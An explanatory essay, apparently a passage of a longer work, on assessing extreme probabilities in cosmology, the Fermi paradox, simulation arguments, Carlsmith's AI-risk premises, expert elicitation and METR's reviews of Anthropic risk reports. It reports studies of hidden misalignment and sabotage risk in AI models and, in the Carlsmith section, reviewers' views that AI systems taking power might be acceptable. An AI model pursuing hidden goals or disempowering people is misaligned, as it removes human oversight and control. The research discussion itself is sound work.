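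Another reader observed that it is often unclear what a p(doom) assumes about efforts to prevent the disaster. If astronomers were sure to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but cancelling the deflection programme for that reason would be a mistake. MIRI's figure avoids this problem because it explicitly assumes no aggressive response from governments. Many other estimates are given without their assumptions, which makes them hard to use in deciding how to respond.

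Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of possible risks and help even if the risk is negligible. The first reader agreed, and added that the policies should also help if the risk is high. A government can adopt such policies, where they exist, without settling on a probability. In the example above, though, the range from 0.01% to 10% includes values on both sides of 0.25%, and the government still has to either impose the restriction or not.

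## When certainty about a premise on cosmology is defensible

Some estimates of what advanced AI could lead to include the settlement of other stars and galaxies. People or AI systems might eventually do this if the systems can build spacecraft and factories without human help. Anyone who estimates how much the world would gain or lose has to make assumptions about the universe, and often gives them a probability of 0 or 1 without saying so.

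| Premise | Value often assumed | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The expansion of space will keep accelerating | 1 | Limits how many galaxies anyone could reach |
| Another civilisation will compete for those galaxies | 0 | Gives all of them to humanity or its AI systems |
| The universe is infinite | 0 | Keeps the total amount of life finite |
| We live in a simulation | 0 | Makes the galaxies real |

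### How far anything from Earth could travel

The limit on reachable space has the best support of these, because it follows from well-tested physics and a measured expansion. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, explains how it works. Nothing travels faster than light, and space expands while a ship or signal is on its way. In today's distances, a signal that leaves now can cover at most

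reach = c × ∫ dt / a(t)

where c is the speed of light, a(t) is the size of the universe relative to its size today, and the integral runs from now to the end of time. Dark energy is the name for whatever makes the expansion accelerate. If it stays constant, a(t) eventually grows exponentially, the integral is finite, and the reach is about 16 billion light years. That region contains about 20 billion galaxies and at least 10²¹ stars, but makes up only about 5% of the volume we can observe. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already outside it. We see them by old light, and nothing we send now could arrive.

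The doubtful part is the future of dark energy. If it fades to almost nothing, the size of the universe will grow in proportion to t^(2/3). The integral of t^(−2/3) is 3t^(1/3), which grows without limit, so a signal could reach any galaxy given enough time. *Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026) lists this fading as one of three possible fates. In the others, dark energy regains its strength, or its density becomes negative and the universe collapses in a Big Crunch.

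Recent evidence doesn't settle whether the universe will eventually collapse. *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025* (Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues, 2025) analysed a large survey of galaxies together with other data and found "compelling evidence" that dark energy is decaying. In one model, it found a 93.8% preference for a change that may end in collapse. That percentage assumes that the model is right, so it isn't a credence in collapse. *For nearly three decades, standard cosmology has treated dark energy* (Space Daily, 2026) reports that a newer catalogue of 2,884 exploding stars only slightly strengthened the hint that dark energy is changing. *The Universe is Still Running Away From Us* (Thompson, 2026) describes a study that rejected an earlier claim that the expansion might already be slowing down. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) calls a Big Crunch a "remote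 possibility".

A credence above 99% in the limit of 16 billion light years is hard to justify because it requires near-certainty about how dark energy will behave for the rest of time. A limit over a shorter period is much safer. As long as space doesn't start shrinking, nothing that leaves Earth today can cover more than a billion light years, measured in today's distances, in the next billion years.

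The remaining doubt can matter a great deal in an expected-value calculation. If dark energy has a 1% chance of fading, and civilisation could then reach a thousand times as many galaxies, that 1% contributes about ten times as much to the expected number of galaxies reached as the other 99%.

### The Drake equation with and without uncertainty

The physicist Enrico Fermi asked in 1950 why nobody had seen any aliens, given how many stars there are. The puzzle is now called the Fermi paradox, and people usually support it with the Drake equation:

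N = R* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

N is the average number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy. R* is the number of stars that form each year, f_p is the fraction of stars with planets, and n_e is the average number of habitable planets around each of those stars. Life starts on a fraction f_l of the habitable planets, becomes intelligent on a fraction f_i of those, and becomes detectable on a fraction f_c of the planets with intelligent life. L is the number of years a civilisation stays detectable.

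Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the paradox comes from estimating the number of civilisations with a single value for each factor, as if it were known exactly. In their toy example, a star produces a civilisation only if nine things go right, and each could have any probability from 0 to 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for all nine gives one chance in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is e^(−100), or 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. When a computer instead draws each probability at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time.

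The mean number of civilisations is 100 either way, but with random draws the median is about 9, and roughly a quarter of the draws give an expected number below one. All the stars share the same nine probabilities, so a few low values can leave the whole galaxy without civilisations.

When Bates applied this method to AI risk, spreading out independent inputs did not change the mean probability of catastrophe. But the probability of an empty galaxy depends on how often the product of the inputs is tiny, and spreading out the inputs makes tiny products much more common.

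Sandberg and colleagues then did the calculation for the real Drake equation twice, once by recombining published estimates at random and once by choosing their own range for each factor. They counted humanity as alone in the galaxy if N was below 1, and as alone in the observable universe if N was below 10⁻¹⁰.

| Calculation | Median N | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|---|
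| Published estimates, recombined | 100 | 30% | 10% |
| Their own ranges | 0.32 | 52% | 38% |
| The same, given no signals from 1,000 stars | 0.19 | 53% | 39% |
| The same, given that nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 8 × 10⁻³⁵ | 99.6% | 85% |

### The factor that decides the answer

Most of the uncertainty in Sandberg and colleagues' own ranges for the Drake equation comes from f_l, the fraction of habitable planets where life starts. They gave the number of times life would start on a habitable planet a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. Even when they set every other factor to its most optimistic published value, they get a 32% chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe.

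Nobody has measured that 50. It is based partly on how long a protein would take to fold if it had to find its shape by random search, which is far longer than the age of the universe. Critics reply that early life may have used unidentified chemical shortcuts. They also point out that a fraction can't exceed 1, so widening its range mostly adds low values.

The result is very sensitive to the chosen spread. Baak and Snoek (2026) reran the model in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* and got 26% instead of 38%. The model gives about 26% if the 50 refers to natural logarithms, which makes the spread about 22 powers of ten. A spread of 10 powers of ten gives roughly 10%, and a spread of 5 gives roughly 1%.

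A narrow range can also imply a probability of exactly zero that is easy to miss. Suppose a critic gives f_l the same range as f_i, from 0.001 to 1. The lowest possible N is then 10⁻⁸, so the probability that humanity is alone in the observable universe is exactly 0. But the critic has assumed that life starts on at least one habitable planet in a thousand, which nobody can know from a single example.

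To be nearly certain that other civilisations exist, scientists would need evidence that life starts easily and often becomes intelligent. They don't have it, though finding a second, independent origin of life on Mars would support the claim that life starts easily. They also lack a theory showing that life is astronomically unlikely to start, which they would need to be nearly certain that humanity is alone.

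The lack of alien signals is weaker evidence that we are alone than it seems. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, calculate the chance that a signal would have reached us during the roughly 65 years we have been able to detect one. Across a wide range of assumptions, the median chance is below 42%, and it is below 6% if life usually takes as long to develop technology as it did on Earth. If the chance was 6%, we were 94% likely to hear nothing even if other civilisations exist, so hearing nothing favours the hypothesis that we are alone by a likelihood ratio of only 1.06.

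The 99.6% in the table comes from our not having seen any settlers, which would be much stronger evidence if we could be sure of noticing them. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread through space without making changes we would notice. If we had a 10% chance of overlooking even a crowded galaxy, finding nothing would favour an empty one by at most 10 to 1. That can raise the 52% to at most 92%, however many stars astronomers search.

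### Survival and the date of the Earth's formation

Life's survival on Earth for nearly four billion years is only weak evidence of safety, for the same reason as in the collider case. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) gives an extreme example. If disasters sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, observers would exist only on the few planets that had escaped by chance, and all of them would see a history without such a disaster.

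Survival is evidence of safety if some places are safer than others. Suppose 500 planets are safe and 500 each have a 90% chance of destruction. About 550 will survive, 500 of them safe, so a survivor can be about 91% sure that her planet is safe. But if the danger is the same everywhere, survivors will see no past catastrophe whether the danger is high or low. To learn anything from that record, they would have to take into account how many observers would survive at each level of danger, which is disputed.

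Tegmark and Bostrom avoid the problem by using evidence that could have been different and still left observers to see it. The other planets in the solar system have existed for 4.6 billion years, and none has turned into a black hole or a lump of strange matter. We would still be here to notice if one had. Astronomers can also see stars more than 10 billion years old.

This evidence doesn't cover vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Nobody could see it happen elsewhere, because the light from the event would arrive at the same moment as the destruction. For this case, Tegmark and Bostrom use the date of the Earth's formation, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If disasters strike a region once every τ billion years on average, its chance of lasting until time t is e^(−t/τ). The formation dates that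 observers find should therefore follow

(rate at which habitable planets form at t) × e^(−t/τ)

When τ is small, almost all observers live on planets that formed early. If τ is 1 billion years, for example, a region still intact 5 billion years after the Big Bang has a 1 in 60 chance of lasting until 9.1 billion years. Since the Earth formed late, τ is probably not small. Tegmark and Bostrom conclude that it is above 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence, and above 1.1 billion years with 99.9% confidence.

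Kent objects in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that this argument works only for disasters that could ruin a region before its planets exist. If a disaster, such as an asteroid impact, can only destroy existing planets, a planet's chance of surviving its first 4.6 billion years is the same whenever it formed, so we can't infer the danger from its formation date. The objection is correct for asteroids and strangelets, but vacuum decay would destroy a region whether or not its planets had formed. Kent also notes that the bound for particle colliders depends on natural collisions being at least 1,000 times as dangerous as man-made ones, a ratio that could be as low as 10 on cautious assumptions.

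It is therefore defensible to assign a near-zero probability to a natural disaster sterilising Earth this century, with some allowance for error in the argument. The argument doesn't extend to AI, because Tegmark and Bostrom exclude disasters that only new technology makes possible, and we can't learn how dangerous such technology is from four billion years without it.

### What our own existence shows about other civilisations

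Observer selection also affects whether humanity's existence is evidence that civilisations are common. In *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, Kipping and Lewis (2024) treat humanity's existence as uninformative on this point, because only a species that exists can ask the question. They expect civilisations to occupy either almost none of the available places or almost all of them, since anything in between would require the rates at which civilisations arise and die out to be closely balanced. They rule out a nearly full universe, partly because the Earth had no civilisation for most of its history. That leaves a nearly empty one, but it could still contain many civilisations if the number of available places is huge.

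Baak and Snoek count humanity as evidence. They compare it to judging whether a coin is fair after it has landed heads several times in a row. We use the probability those tosses had before they happened, even though we now know how they landed. Likewise, if the expected number of civilisations in the observable universe is n, the chance of at least one was 1 − e^(−n). This is below 5% when n is below 0.051, so Baak and Snoek exclude those values. In their version of the model, the probability that humanity is alone in the observable universe falls from 26% to 2.4%.

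They acknowledge that this use of our existence is disputed. The cutoff also assigns zero probability to every value of n below 0.051. They could have avoided this by weighting each value by 1 − e^(−n), as Bayes' rule requires if humanity's existence counts as evidence.

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, begin by arguing that humanity looks surprisingly early. They assume that evolution has to complete several "hard steps", each of which usually takes longer than a planet stays habitable. With n such steps, the chance of completing them all by time T is proportional to Tⁿ. If there are six, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Most advanced life should then appear in the distant future, around long-lived stars.

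Hanson and colleagues propose that some civilisations are "grabby", meaning that they expand quickly, visibly change the space they control and prevent new civilisations from arising there. Any other civilisation therefore has to evolve before they arrive. Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe, and that we could meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years. In their account, we don't see them because they travel at close to the speed of light, so their light arrives only shortly before they do. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life (2024)* disputes the model they start from, proposing that humans, or something like them, were a more predictable result of evolution than that model implies.

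The answer also depends on how observers should reason about themselves. The self-indication assumption (SIA) favours a hypothesis in proportion to how many observers like us it predicts. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) treats us as picked at random from the observers who actually exist, so it favours hypotheses on which we are typical. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* applies both rules to the same evidence. Under SIA, we should be almost certain that many grabby civilisations will appear in the region we could affect. Under SSA, we should be about 85% confident that none will, unless we are sure that planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life. Someone undecided between the rules would give such civilisations about a 57% chance. A probability near 0 or 1 therefore requires near-certainty about which rule is right, and philosophers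 still dispute that.

The doomsday argument depends on the same choice. About 100 billion people have been born so far. Suppose the final total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. If a woman treats herself as randomly picked from everyone who will ever live, she is 1,000 times as likely to be among the first 200 billion if the smaller total is correct, so a 1% credence in that total rises to 91%. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) uses related reasoning to put the risk of a global catastrophe above 0.2% a year, or about 18% a century. SIA cancels the effect in this example because it favors the larger total by the same factor of 1,000. *Apocalypse Now?* argues that SIA fails to cancel the effect once we consider how observers might be spread through the universe, while *How to Select Observers* (2020) finds no doomsday effect in the basic case.

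### An infinite universe

Nobody can see whether space goes on forever, because light from far enough away has not had time to arrive. Astronomers can measure its curvature, however, and space appears to be flat or very nearly flat, so the angles of even an enormous triangle add up to 180 degrees or very close to it. In the simplest models, space is infinite if it is perfectly flat, but finite, like the surface of a ball, if it has even a slight positive curvature.

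Astronomers could discover that space is finite, by measuring a clear positive curvature or finding the same pattern of galaxies in two directions, but they could never observe that it is infinite. Every measurement has a margin of error, so none can show that the curvature is exactly zero. Even flat space could be finite if it joined up with itself, as in a video game where a player leaves the screen on the right and comes back on the left.

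A credence near 1 that the universe is infinite would have to come from theory. Nautilus describes a Copernican argument that if our part of the universe isn't special, there should be infinitely many galaxies like ours. But the Earth's surface is finite, even though no part of it is an edge or centre. A credence near 0 would require a discovery that astronomers haven't made, so neither extreme is defensible at present.

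An infinite universe contains infinitely more observers than any finite one, so the self-indication assumption (SIA) would raise any positive prior in an infinite universe to 1. This is a strong objection to SIA, since nobody should be able to learn the size of the universe without looking at it.

The expansion of space limits how far anyone can travel, whether the universe is finite or infinite. But an infinite universe complicates comparisons of total value. According to an estimate that the Center on Long-Term Risk quotes, a flat and infinite universe would contain an exact copy of each of us about 10^(10^29) metres away. If it contains infinitely many happy people, settling another 20 billion galaxies doesn't increase the total. A forecaster can avoid this problem by comparing only the outcomes that people on Earth could affect. If she states that limit, she doesn't need to assign a probability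 to the universe being infinite.

### Living in a simulation

In 2003 Nick Bostrom argued that if advanced civilisations run many detailed simulations of people like us, most people like us are simulated. With S simulated people and R real ones, the natural estimate of our chance of being simulated is S/(S + R), which is close to 1 when S is much larger than R.

Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, objects that nobody has shown such simulations to be possible. Suppose we assign a 50% probability that they never exist, and assume that if they do, there are 1,000 simulated civilisations for every real one. The probability that we are simulated is then ½ × 1,000/1,001, or just under 50%. Assuming more simulations brings it closer to 50% but never above it. If humanity began running them, we could rule out the possibility that they never exist, and the probability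 would rise to 99.9%.

The 50% comes from the even starting odds, and someone who began at 10% would stay below 10%. The 50% also depends on not using the self-indication assumption (SIA), which weights each possibility by how many civilisations like ours it contains. Under SIA, the possibility with simulations gets 1,001 times the weight, and the probability that we are simulated is 99.8%, even though humanity has run no such simulations.

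Counting every observer equally is another assumption. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) instead uses a formula that weights each mind partly by what it runs on. With such weights, an observer could be more likely to be real than simulated even if simulated people outnumbered real ones.

A credence near 0 requires strong reasons to think that computers can't produce experiences like ours, or that almost nobody who could run such simulations would do so. A credence near 1 requires that the simulations are possible and common, and that simulated minds count for about as much as real ones. No well-tested theory or relevant record supports any of these claims.

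Assuming there is no chance that we live in a simulation usually has little effect on an estimate of how many stars an AI-built civilisation could settle. If simulated people could settle no real stars, raising that chance from 0% to 10% would lower the expected number by only a tenth. Raising it to 99.9% would divide the number by a thousand, and the case for a probability that high depends almost entirely on how we count observers.

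## How a reviewer should challenge an extreme probability

Most readers of a forecast can't settle how to count observers, or whether AI systems with different goals will all seek power. They can still question the person who supplied the 99.9% or the 0.001%. Seven questions are worth asking, in this order:

1. Which question did you answer, and what did you assume? People misread questions and forget conditions, and nothing else is worth checking until this is clear.
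2. What is the number in odds, and which familiar event is about as likely? Someone who writes 0.1% to mean "very unlikely" may not have pictured one chance in 1,000.
3. How likely is it that the claim is false, and what would you say for an earlier or later deadline? The answers have to fit together, and careless ones often don't.
4. What supports the number? The ground (a definition, a proof or a long record, for example) limits how extreme the number can be and shows when it will stop applying.
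5. How likely is that ground to fail, and what would the probability be then? Multiplying the two answers gives a floor under a tiny probability.
6. What could you observe that would move the number tenfold? Someone who can't think of anything may be treating the claim as certain, whatever number she wrote down.
7. What does the model give with 1% or 99% in place of the number? Publishing both results lets readers see how much of the conclusion depends on one judgement.

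The original number should stay on record throughout. If an editor quietly changes 0.001% to 1%, later readers can't tell whether the new number reflects the forecaster's belief or the editor's caution. A reviewer can answer the seventh question without anyone's help, so a reviewer with thirty premises to check can start there and ask the other questions only about the inputs that matter.

It also helps to ask what the number was for. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, point out that people use such probabilities to predict disasters, to rank them, or merely to agree on a placeholder so that other work can proceed. A placeholder can be very rough and still serve that purpose, but it becomes a problem when somebody copies it into a cost-benefit calculation.

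### The computer scientist and the sixth premise

Carlsmith's sixth premise is that if AI systems permanently disempower humanity, this will be an existential catastrophe. An anonymous academic computer scientist gave it a probability far below 0.1%, while the other reviewers who answered gave between 50% and 98%. The people who compiled the answers suspected that the computer scientist had misread the premise.

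The scientist could have been answering any of three questions:

- If AI systems permanently disempower humanity, how likely is that to be an existential catastrophe? (This is what Carlsmith asked.)
- How likely is AI to cause an existential catastrophe at all?
- If AI systems permanently disempower humanity, how likely are people to die out?

The second reading would make the product far too low, because it counts the scientist's doubts about the earlier premises twice. Suppose the first five premises multiply to 0.5%, and the scientist meant that the whole disaster has a 0.05% chance. The right entry for premise 6 is then 10%, since 10% of 0.5% is 0.05%. Entering 0.05% instead gives a total of 0.00025%, which is 200 times too low.

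A reviewer can't tell from the scientist's overall estimate, below 0.001%, which question the scientist was answering. The estimate is consistent with the product of the scientist's answers, but it is also "far below 0.1%", as we would expect if the scientist had given the chance of the whole disaster twice.

Restating the answer as odds might have exposed a mistake. Taken literally, "far below 0.1%" means the scientist would bet at more than 999 to 1 that permanent disempowerment would *not* be an existential catastrophe. In 1,000 imagined futures where AI systems have permanently taken power from everyone, humanity's long-term potential would be intact in at least 999. Many people who had given that answer would want to reread the question after seeing it restated this way.

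Changing the deadline is an even better test. If the scientist was answering Carlsmith's question, moving the deadline from 2070 to 2040 should make little difference, because the question already assumes the disempowerment has happened. If the answer falls sharply, the scientist was probably estimating the probability of the whole disaster.

The reviewer can next ask what supports the number. The summary of the scientist's objections mentions human misuse of AI, the definition of APS systems and the possibility that early accidents would prompt people to fix things. None of these is a reason to think permanent disempowerment would be harmless, which makes a misreading more likely. Other reviewers did give such reasons. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who gave the premise 50%, thought that AI systems nobody had managed to correct might be only subtly misaligned, and might even have better values than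 people. Christian Tarsney, who gave it 80%, thought it plausible that people ought to have handed over power in some of these cases anyway. Going from Aschenbrenner's 50% to 0.1% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1,000.

Suppose the scientist does have an argument, for instance that any system clever enough to take over would be wise enough to treat people well. If the argument has a 10% chance of being wrong, and catastrophe is 90% likely in that case, the probability of premise 6 is at least 9%. To defend 0.1% with the same 90% figure, the scientist would have to put the argument's chance of being wrong no higher than one in 900.

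The last step is to rerun the model. The scientist gave 50% for premise 2 and well under 1% for premise 5, left premise 3 blank, and gave only lower limits for premises 1 and 4. Setting those last three to 1 gives the highest total that the answers allow:

| Probability used for premise 6 | Highest possible total |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (the top of the scientist's range) | 0.0005% |
| 1% | 0.005% |
| 99% | 0.5% |

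A misreading could therefore have lowered the total by a factor of about 1,000. Correcting it would still leave the total below 0.5%, because the scientist gave a low answer to premise 5. A reviewer with time for only one more conversation should discuss premise 5.

Correcting the scientist's total to 0.5% also modestly raises the pooled estimate, the geometric mean of odds for all twelve reviewers, from 1.3% to 2.1%. Leaving the scientist out would raise it to 2.4%.

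If nobody can reach the scientist, an analyst may still need a working figure. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the scientist misread the question, and that in that case the scientist's answer to the question Carlsmith asked would be 95%. Her estimate of the scientist's answer is then about 48%. She should label this figure as hers and put it in a separate column. The compilers of the reviews handled the problem well by leaving the original answer in its cell and writing "possible misinterpretation of premise?" beside it.

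Publishing two results is risky because, as Rowe and Beard warn, policymakers and journalists often turn a range into a single estimate by taking its middle or one of its ends. The reviewer should therefore state which assumption produces each result. For example, "0.005% if premise 6 is 1%, and 0.5% if it is 99%" is harder to misuse than "0.005% to 0.5%".

### Observations that would move a number tenfold

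Asking what evidence would change a forecaster's mind also tests whether her numbers fit together. Let H be the catastrophe, p her credence in it, and E an observation that would raise that credence to 10p. Then

p = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not-E) × P(not-E) ≥ 10p × P(E)

so P(E) can be at most 1/10. Suppose a woman puts a catastrophe at 0.1%, says that a certain kind of AI accident would raise this to 1%, and gives the accident a 30% chance. Those answers are inconsistent, because 30% of 1% is already 0.3%. She must raise her first number, lower the chance of the accident, or admit that the accident would impress her less than she said.

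A reviewer can easily ask which observations would change an estimate, but good ones are harder to find. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each person to name events that would substantially change that person's estimate of extinction by AI before 2100. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, in some cases assuming an earlier event had occurred. The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much each answer would change their own estimates of extinction.

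McCaslin and colleagues scored the questions by how much a forecaster could expect to learn from the answer, as a percentage of the maximum possible. A question about an event that would change everything scores poorly if the event almost certainly won't happen.

| Question | Score |
|---|---|
| Does AI cause large-scale deaths, with an ineffectual response? | 6.34% |
| By 2030, do AI systems seriously restrict many people's lives in some country, for example by keeping 5% of voters from a national election? | 3.55% |
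| By 2050, do developers have to spend over $5 million disabling an AI that sought power? | 1.59% |
| Does AI reach human-machine intelligence parity? (a popular question on a forecasting platform) | 0.14% |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting platforms. But learning the answer to even the best of them would leave these superforecasters with nearly all their uncertainty about extinction.

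The study was small, and the superforecasters answered quickly about very unlikely events, so the exact scores deserve little trust. People may also be poor judges of how they will react to news. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this when the first questions resolve in 2030. A reviewer can do the same on a smaller scale by writing down the update a forecaster promises and its date. If the event happens and the forecaster doesn't change her probability, the reviewer can ask her why.

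### What established protocols require

Safety agencies and engineers have asked experts for numerical estimates for decades, and they have formal protocols for doing so. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on expert knowledge elicitation in food and feed safety risk assessment* (2014) covers Cooke's method, the Sheffield method and Delphi. Another protocol is IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate").

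| Protocol | What each expert gives | How the answers become one |
|---|---|---|
| Cooke's classical model | A median and a 90% range for each quantity, including some whose true values the analyst knows | An average that gives more weight to experts who did well on the known quantities |
| Sheffield framework (SHELF) | Plausible limits, then values such as the median and quartiles | The group discusses them and agrees on one curve |
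| IDEA | A lowest, a highest and a best estimate, revised after discussion | Usually a plain average |
| Delphi | Anonymous estimates with reasons, revised over several rounds | A summary such as the median |

Cooke's model has the best test record, because every study that uses it also tests its experts on quantities with known values. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke examined 33 such studies, using some of the known quantities to set the experts' weights and the rest to check them. The weighted average beat the plain average in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that rewards both accuracy and narrow ranges. The weighted average gave narrower but less accurate ranges on the quantities held back for checking.

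Calibration tests have too few questions to check extreme probabilities. A typical study asks experts for 90% ranges on ten or twenty known quantities, so a perfectly calibrated expert would miss about one or two. By the rule of three, an expert would have to answer about 3,000 questions without a miss to support one-in-1,000 judgements. The model that combines the experts' answers offers some protection against an expert who writes zero. It averages probabilities instead of odds, so one zero can't force the combined probability to zero.

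In SHELF, experts give limits that they would be very surprised to see the true value fall outside, but they don't treat values beyond those limits as impossible. The probability assigned to such values depends mostly on the curve the group chooses. Suppose the experts agree that a quantity has a median of 0 and an upper quartile of 1, with a symmetrical spread. If they fit a normal curve, there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the quantity exceeds 4.6. If they fit a common heavier-tailed curve, Student's t with three degrees of freedom, that point moves to 13.4. Both curves fit the same answers, so a facilitator should tell the experts what extremes their chosen curve implies and ask whether they believe them. SHELF has also been tested much less than Cooke's model, because it produces one agreed judgement and doesn't require questions with known answers.

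IDEA's developers tested it on world events in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The tournament used the Brier score, so the results provide little evidence of how well IDEA works for tiny probabilities. Asking for the lowest and highest plausible values is still useful at the extremes, because a forecaster who answers "0.001%, but perhaps as high as 2%" has shown that the first figure is fragile.

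EFSA emphasizes framing the question and documenting the process, which would have helped most with Carlsmith's sixth premise. But its verbal probability scale puts everything from 0% to 1% into one category, "almost impossible". That is sensible for most questions about food, but the category doesn't distinguish a one-in-200 chance of catastrophe from a one-in-a-billion chance.

A full workshop would be excessive for checking a single number. According to *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2024), EFSA also trains people in a semi-formal method for use within its existing working groups. A reviewer of an AI forecast can probably hope for at most something on that scale, with a written question, separate answers and a record of the reasons. The protocols are good at making people answer the same question and show their uncertainty, but nobody has shown that any of them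 makes a probability of one in 10,000 accurate.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Misalignment is the tendency of an AI system to pursue goals that its developers didn't intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that hidden misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is "very unlikely" in the company's models. It supports this with four narrower claims, two of which use the word "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely".

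How small "very unlikely" can be depends on how much the evidence behind the four claims overlaps. As an illustration, "unlikely" could mean 10% and "somewhat unlikely" 30%. If each claim reflects separate evidence and the starting odds are even, the combined odds are 1/9 × 1/9 × 3/7 × 3/7, or a probability of about 0.2%. If all four reflect the same evidence, the probability stays near 10%.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that section's argument on behalf of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was indeed low. They attributed this mainly to the models not being capable enough to cause one, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate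 for confidently ruling out misalignment".

A reader who looked only at the conclusions would miss that the two organisations agreed for different reasons. Those reasons affect how long the conclusion will hold. Good alignment training might also keep a more capable successor safe, but limited capability no longer supports the conclusion once the next model is more capable, and forecasters have recently underestimated how soon that happens.

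Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk, so their agreement is limited evidence that the risk is low. Suppose reviewers would call the risk low 95% of the time when it is low and 70% of the time when it is high. Someone who initially thought there was a 20% chance that the risk was high should lower that only to about 16% after reviewers call it low.

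The October review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions, and METR reports that its conclusions didn't change. For METR's November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also supplied extensive private data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

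Reviewers have also judged the conclusion separately from the argument in earlier reviews. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the evaluators accepted that the risk of sabotage was low but disputed part of the argument for that conclusion. In a review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) found several supporting claims weak but agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. That track record is good evidence about similar uses of the same model.

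In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. Anthropic had based that claim mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Even if all 16 had agreed and had been a random sample, up to about 17% of such staff could still have disagreed. A survey like that can't support a probability far below 1%, although the probability may still be right.

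METR's own judgements need checking too. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on one of its investigations, argues that AI companies' safety claims are currently too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wants outside evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and tell a careful evaluator from one that is friendly to the company. In the October review, for instance, Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that were missing from the public version of Anthropic's report. These led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, but outsiders could not check this.

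### Whether the questions push everything towards the middle

If reviewers ask seven questions about an estimate of 0.01% and none about an estimate of 20%, forecasters will soon learn to say 20%. Reviewers can create this pressure without meaning to. The fifth question adds to it, because allowing for the chance that an argument is mistaken nearly always raises a tiny probability. Reviewers can correct for this by asking the same questions about moderate estimates.

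A reviewer can also ask for the same probability over a different period, and many estimates will fail this check. Suppose someone gives AI catastrophe a 10% chance within ten years and, when asked about 2100, says 10% again. Her answers imply that there is no risk between the end of the first decade and 2100. If she keeps the figure for 2100 and thinks the risk is evenly spread, her figure for the decade should be about 1.4%. If she keeps the figure for the decade and expects the same rate to continue, her figure for 2100 should be about 54%. The check can't settle which figure she should keep, but keeping the one for 2100 moves her estimate for the decade further from 50%.

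Comparison with a familiar risk can also change an estimate. Someone who gave a risk 1% because it was the smallest number she could think of may prefer one in a million after seeing how likely people are to die from lightning. The reviewer should record that change as readily as a change in the other direction.

Some extreme probabilities pass every test, such as the British lottery player's one-in-45-million chance of the jackpot. Over two draws a week for fifty years, it correctly implies a chance of about one in 8,700. If the machine were biased, she wouldn't know which numbers it favoured, so her chance in a single draw would still be about one in 45 million. A reviewer who raised her probability to 1% out of caution would be wrong.

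Thorstad's estimate for Carlsmith's model is a harder case. Raising his two lowest inputs, 0.1% and 0.5%, to 1% each changes the total from one in 4.5 million to about one in 227,000, which is still low. Raising both to 99% gives 4.3%, so his low total depends on these inputs being low but not on their exact values.

He would find only the fifth question difficult. If his objections to premise 3 turned out to be mistaken, he might have to accept a probability near Carlsmith's 40%. To keep his 0.1%, he would then need to put the chance of such a mistake below one in 400. That much confidence is hard to justify in a philosophical argument about systems nobody has built. If he could show that premise 3 is very unlikely even without those objections, the reviewer should not challenge the 0.1%.
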